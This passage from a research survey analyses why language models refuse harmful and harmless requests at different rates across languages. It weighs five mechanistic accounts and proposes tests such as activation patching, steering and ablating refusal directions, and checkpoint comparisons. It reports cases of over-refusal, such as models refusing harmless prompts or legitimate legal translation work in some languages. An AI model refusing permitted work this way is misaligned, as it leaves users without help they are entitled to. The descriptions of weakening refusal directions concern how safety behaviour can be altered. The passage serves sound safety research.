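Gemma-2-9B shows a quite different pattern in Greek, where it refused slightly fewer requests of both kinds (94.4% of harmful and 0.4% of harmless) than in English (97.9% and 2.0%). The difference in log-odds of refusal between harmful and harmless requests is similar in the two languages (8.3 in Greek and 7.7 in English), so a higher threshold or a fall in every score would fit. The Greek figure is rough because 0.4% is only two refusals.

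Researchers need activations, not just refusal rates, to tell whether the steepness is lower or the scores have moved closer to the threshold from both sides. The formula also allows subject matter to affect refusal, because a single threshold per language can't explain how Chinese companies' models answered the political requests.

Two further quantities affect what a test records. Let P(refuse) now mean the probability that the model tries to withhold what the request asks for. Let r be the share of those attempts that decline openly instead of deflecting, and w the share of responses that are intelligible. Then

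measured refusal rate = P(refuse) × r × w

A low w accounts for most of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal gap in Dahir's Somali test.

### Five accounts compared

Five main explanations are possible. The model may recognise harm only weakly in some languages. It may recognise harm but give every request in a language a lower harm score, while its threshold for refusing stays the same. Routing may depend on language, so that the same recognised harm leads to different responses. The last layers, which turn a decision into words, may work differently in each language. Or a safety classifier outside the model may cover some languages better than others.

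In the table, "partly" means that the account fits only some cases or needs an extra assumption.

| Fact | Weak recognition | Shifted scores | Routing by language | Late processing | Outside classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer harmful refusals in low-resource languages, few harmless ones | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| More over-refusal in some languages | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
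| Refusals only in English | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political answers change form | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Directions transfer from some languages only | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Models differ on the same language | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

If a model recognises harm only weakly in a language, its scores for harmful requests fall towards those for harmless ones. It then refuses fewer harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, which is the pattern in most low-resource languages. Weak recognition also explains why directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik mostly fail. Each direction is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests, and when those averages hardly differ, the result is mostly noise.

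But weak recognition doesn't explain how often a model refuses when it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In both Amharic and Yoruba, Qwen refused harmful requests about as often as harmless ones, yet its overall refusal rate was about 5% in Amharic and about 42% in Yoruba, so something else must set the overall rate. Weak recognition also doesn't explain why political answers change form in Chinese, since Liu and colleagues found that most of the models could classify those requests correctly.

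Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower average scores in all three models. When they strengthened the harmfulness direction in Qwen by increasing amounts, refusal peaked at larger amounts for lower-resource languages. Both results fit an explanation in which the scores are lower but the threshold for refusal stays the same.

However, if a language moved every activation by the same amount u, the harmfulness direction would not change:

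(μ_H + u) − (μ_N + u) = μ_H − μ_N

Ivanova found that a direction computed from Bashkir requests doesn't work as well as the English one, although the two should work equally well if the only difference between the languages were a shift in every score. The choice of layer may be part of the reason, since the Bashkir direction was more similar to the English one in later layers. A shift in every score also can't explain Qwen's results in Yoruba.

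*LSR* proposes a related idea called refusal centroid drift. It suggests that text in low-resource languages lies too far from the region of activation space that the model associates with refusal. It measures drift as 1 − R_L/R_EN, where R_L and R_EN are the refusal rates in the other language and in English, and reports 0.55 for Igala, a Nigerian language. The formula doesn't use activations, so it restates the refusal gap without explaining it. Llama's drift in Somali would be 0.93, although most of the responses it gave in place of refusals were off-topic or garbled.

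Routing by language fits most of the facts because it would let a model respond differently to the same subject in each language. The best evidence comes from GLM-Z1-9B, which answered all of Frank's political prompts in English but refused some in Chinese.

The account's main weakness is that it could describe a model that refuses more in Somali than in English just as easily as one that refuses less. It can't make predictions without a rule for which languages get which responses, and the obvious candidate is the mix of refusal examples in training. However, the routing can't be entirely separate for each language, because the multilingual training by Neuwinger and colleagues also made models safer in languages the training didn't include.

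**Late processing.** Translation can test this account because the model reads one language and writes another. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) had models translate and summarise criminal-law texts. A Llama model's odds of refusing were more than seven times as high when writing in French as when writing in German. Texts that need translating into French aren't in French, so poor recognition of harm in French can't be the cause. An OpenAI GPT-OSS model refused most often when writing in Italian and least often when writing in English.

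Both models also refused more often when the instruction was in the source text's language rather than the target language, with odds about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. Late processing of the output language can't easily explain this difference. The difference also isn't evidence that the last layers determine refusal, since a model could take the required output language into account much earlier.

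Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harmfulness direction at different layers of Sarvam-30B. Doing so between layers 5 and 10 made the model refuse 80% to 93% of harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with only 29% at layer 14 of 19. This suggests that the model mostly settles whether to refuse by the middle of the network. But the late layers also affect refusal. Weakening a component in the last layer that opposes refusal made the model refuse 54% of such requests and only one of 35 harmless ones. Neither result shows that the late layers cause the gap between languages.

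Researchers usually run open models on their own computers, without the developer's separate safety classifiers, so these classifiers can't explain the gaps that Aziz and colleagues or Dahir found, or GLM-Z1's refusals in Chinese.

For commercial models, classifiers are harder to rule out. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's platform as refusals and could not separate them from the model's own behaviour. When they asked Doubao in Chinese to classify requests instead of answering them, it refused 84.7% of the time for requests about organising in China and never for the matched non-political ones. A filter that reacts to certain text, whatever the task, would behave this way, but so would a model trained to refuse when it sees that text. A classifier built around English terms could also explain why GPT-5.2 refused harmless prompts only in English.

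None of the five accounts predicts which model will do best in a given language. Each can fit the wide range of refusal rates in Dahir's Somali test, but only if we assume that the models learned different things.

### Do languages share a middle stage?

Several of these accounts depend on whether a model converts different languages into a common form before deciding how to respond. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found models such as Llama 2 often process other languages through English-like representations in their middle layers. If so, a refusal learned in English should carry over to any language the model can convert into that form.

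Good evidence supports some kind of processing stage shared across languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) gave Llama-3-8B the same questions in five languages. The activations formed separate groups for each language in the early layers, moved together in the middle and separated again near the end. In Sarvam, a classifier identified which of six languages a request used with 99.6% accuracy from layer 1, 40% from layer 11 and 96% from layer 18. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, so even the middle layers kept some information about language.

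Some languages reach the shared stage less completely than others. In Llama-3-8B, activations for Japanese and Korean stayed partly separate from those for other languages, even in the middle layers. These are also the two languages in which the closely related Llama-3.1-8B refused unusually few harmful requests for their resource level. This supports weak recognition, but two languages are not much evidence. A better test is whether harmful and harmless requests are harder to separate in Llama's activations for Japanese than for, say, Arabic. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found a broader trend in R1-Qwen-32B, where activations for high-resource languages were more similar to those for English.

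It is less clear whether the shared stage is really English. A common method, the logit lens, applies the model's final word-choosing step to the activations at an earlier layer to see which words they would produce. Using this method, Kompella and Mahajan found English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9 of Sarvam when requests were in Indian languages. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that in a model that interprets sound, 52.6% of the top words in the middle layers were English and 38.5% were Chinese when the recordings and prompts were all in English.

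How English a model's middle layers look also depends on the method and the model. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared several methods on up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens made the middle layers look much more English than did a method that compared the activations with typical activations for each language. When translating between two non-English languages, Llama-2-7B gave more probability to English words than Aya-23-8B or Apertus-8B did, both of which are more multilingual.

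One result on refusal is hard to interpret. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* investigated why GPT-5.2 behaved differently in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2's activations are not public, so the paper applied the logit lens to Qwen-2.5-3B instead and compared the words that each layer predicted for 27 pairs of prompts. On a measure where zero means identical predictions, the difference grew from about 0.035 in the early layers to between 0.15 and 0.24 in the late ones. The paper concludes that the model probably represents social groups separately in each language.

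But the model has to finish an English sentence in English and a Swahili one in Swahili, so its predicted words would differ even if the underlying meaning were the same. A stronger result is that the English name for a group rarely appeared while the model read the Swahili version. Its best rank averaged worse than 40,000th out of about 150,000 possible tokens. This is evidence against an English middle stage for these terms, though some of the Swahili translations were wrong.

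A shared stage would have different implications for each account:

- Weak recognition becomes more likely for languages that reach the shared stage poorly and less likely for those that reach it well.
- Shifted scores make sense only if languages share a harmfulness direction, because otherwise their scores are not on a common scale.
- Routing by language needs the model to keep some information about the language, as Sarvam did.
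- Late processing fits well with activations that come together in the middle layers and separate again near the end.
- Outside classifiers are unaffected, since they don't use the model's middle layers.

An English-centred stage would make GPT-5.2's English-only refusals harder to explain. If the model converted the Swahili term for "Black person" into its English equivalent, it should have refused the Swahili prompts too. Either GPT-5.2 doesn't convert the term, or its refusals depend on something else, such as the exact wording or the language of the response.

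### Predicting individual refusals

Most studies compare average refusal rates or test whether scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A harder test is to predict which requests a model will refuse in a language that was not used to fit the explanation. For Swahili, for example, researchers would estimate the steepness and threshold from several other languages, then use the activations for each Swahili request to predict whether the model refuses it. They should leave out unintelligible responses.

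If one threshold predicted the Swahili refusals accurately, that would count against both routing by language and late processing, because the score alone would be enough to predict refusal. If the predictions ranked the requests correctly but overestimated the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for every request, that would count against weak recognition and shifted scores as complete explanations. The model would need a higher score to refuse in Swahili, as it would if its threshold depended on language.

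Aziz and colleagues tuned classifiers with examples from one low-resource language and tested how well the classifiers identified harmful requests in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemma's classifiers averaged 0.912 in the language used for tuning and 0.908 in the others. Llama's fell from 0.804 to 0.628. The same rule for recognising harm may therefore work across languages in Gemma but not in Llama. However, the classifiers predicted whether requests were harmful, not whether the model would refuse them.

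### Swapping activations between translations

Activation patching tests causes more directly. As *When Meanings Meet* (2026) explains, researchers run a model on one prompt, save some of its activations, and use them to replace the corresponding activations while the model processes a second prompt. For refusal, the first prompt could be a harmful request in English that the model refuses, and the second could be the same request in Swahili, which it answers.

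The test needs a control to show that the request's content matters. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) compares activations from the matching prompt with those from a different prompt. It swaps them only at the last position, where the text is the same for every prompt of that kind. A test of refusal should also use activations from a harmless English request.

| English activations used | Effect in Swahili | Counts against |
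|---|---|---|
| Same harmful request | Model refuses in Swahili | Late processing |
| Same harmful request | Model still answers | Weak recognition and shifted scores |
| Harmless request | Model refuses | Weak recognition |

The last result would suggest that the activations caused the model to respond as it does in English, which would support routing by language. Researchers would also have to check the language of each response. If the swap made the model refuse in English, it would have bypassed the late Swahili processing, so the result would provide little evidence about whether that processing works.

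A failed swap would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because the effect of a single swap could fade in later layers. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened Sarvam's harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect had disappeared by the last layer. The model refused reliably only when they repeated the change for every word it wrote.

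### Comparing checkpoints

Developers sometimes release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. These can show whether a gap existed before the model learned to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) used 60 harmful requests to compare five checkpoints of an OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model, which had no post-training, rarely refused and had no working refusal direction. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused nearly all the requests and had a direction very similar to the final model's. Removing that direction had a larger effect at later checkpoints, so further training seems to have made refusal depend on it more.

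Running the same comparison in several languages would help separate the accounts. If the base model distinguished harmful requests from similar-looking harmless ones as well in Swahili as in English, and a refusal gap appeared only after safety training, that would count against weak recognition as the explanation. If the base model was already much worse at this in Swahili, routing and late processing could not fully explain the gap. Finding the gap in checkpoints that researchers run themselves would rule out an outside classifier as its cause.

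Neuwinger and colleagues trained both base models and post-trained models on their multilingual safety data, and both then gave far fewer unsafe answers. Comparing activations before and after this training would show how it worked. If the activations showed no stronger recognition of harmful requests afterwards, but the model refused more of them, the training must have changed something other than recognition.

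### Held-out subjects

Researchers can also fit the formula on some subjects and test it on others. They might estimate a model's Swahili threshold from requests about fraud and theft, then predict its refusals of requests about weapons. Accurate predictions would be evidence against routing that depends on language and subject together. If the predictions were poor even though the requests about different subjects were equally well translated, that would be evidence against any account that gives each language a single shift or threshold.

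Subject matter affects how well classifiers work. Aziz and colleagues tested theirs on IndoSafety, a collection of harmful requests in Indonesian and three regional languages. The classifiers were weakest on requests involving privacy leaks, misleading information or overreliance on chatbots. These requests use less obviously harmful language than requests about weapons, so a classifier cut-off that suits one subject may not suit the other.

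Even so, the classifiers missed only about 5% of the harmful IndoSafety requests, while the unmodified models refused 6% to 16% of them. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the models detect harm without refusing, because the harmless requests in this test were again ordinary instructions, not ones that resembled harmful requests.

### Random-direction controls

Changing a model's activations can affect refusal even if the change has nothing to do with harm. As controls, Frank removed directions for sentiment and formality, as well as random ones. The largest effect came from removing the sentiment direction at one layer, which raised Phi-4-mini's refusals from 3 to 7 out of 48 prompts. An effect of that size from removing a harmfulness or political direction would therefore be weak evidence that the direction has a specific role in refusal.

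If adding a random direction of the same strength restored as many refusals in Swahili as adding the harmfulness direction did, that would remove much of the evidence for shifted scores and undermine the claim that models recognise harm but fail to act on it. In Sarvam, the harmfulness direction produced far more refusals than a random one. Aziz and colleagues found that, in all three models, their classifiers identified harmful requests better than classifiers based on a random direction. That control tested only how well the classifiers sorted requests, so it can't show whether adding a random direction would also have restored refusals.
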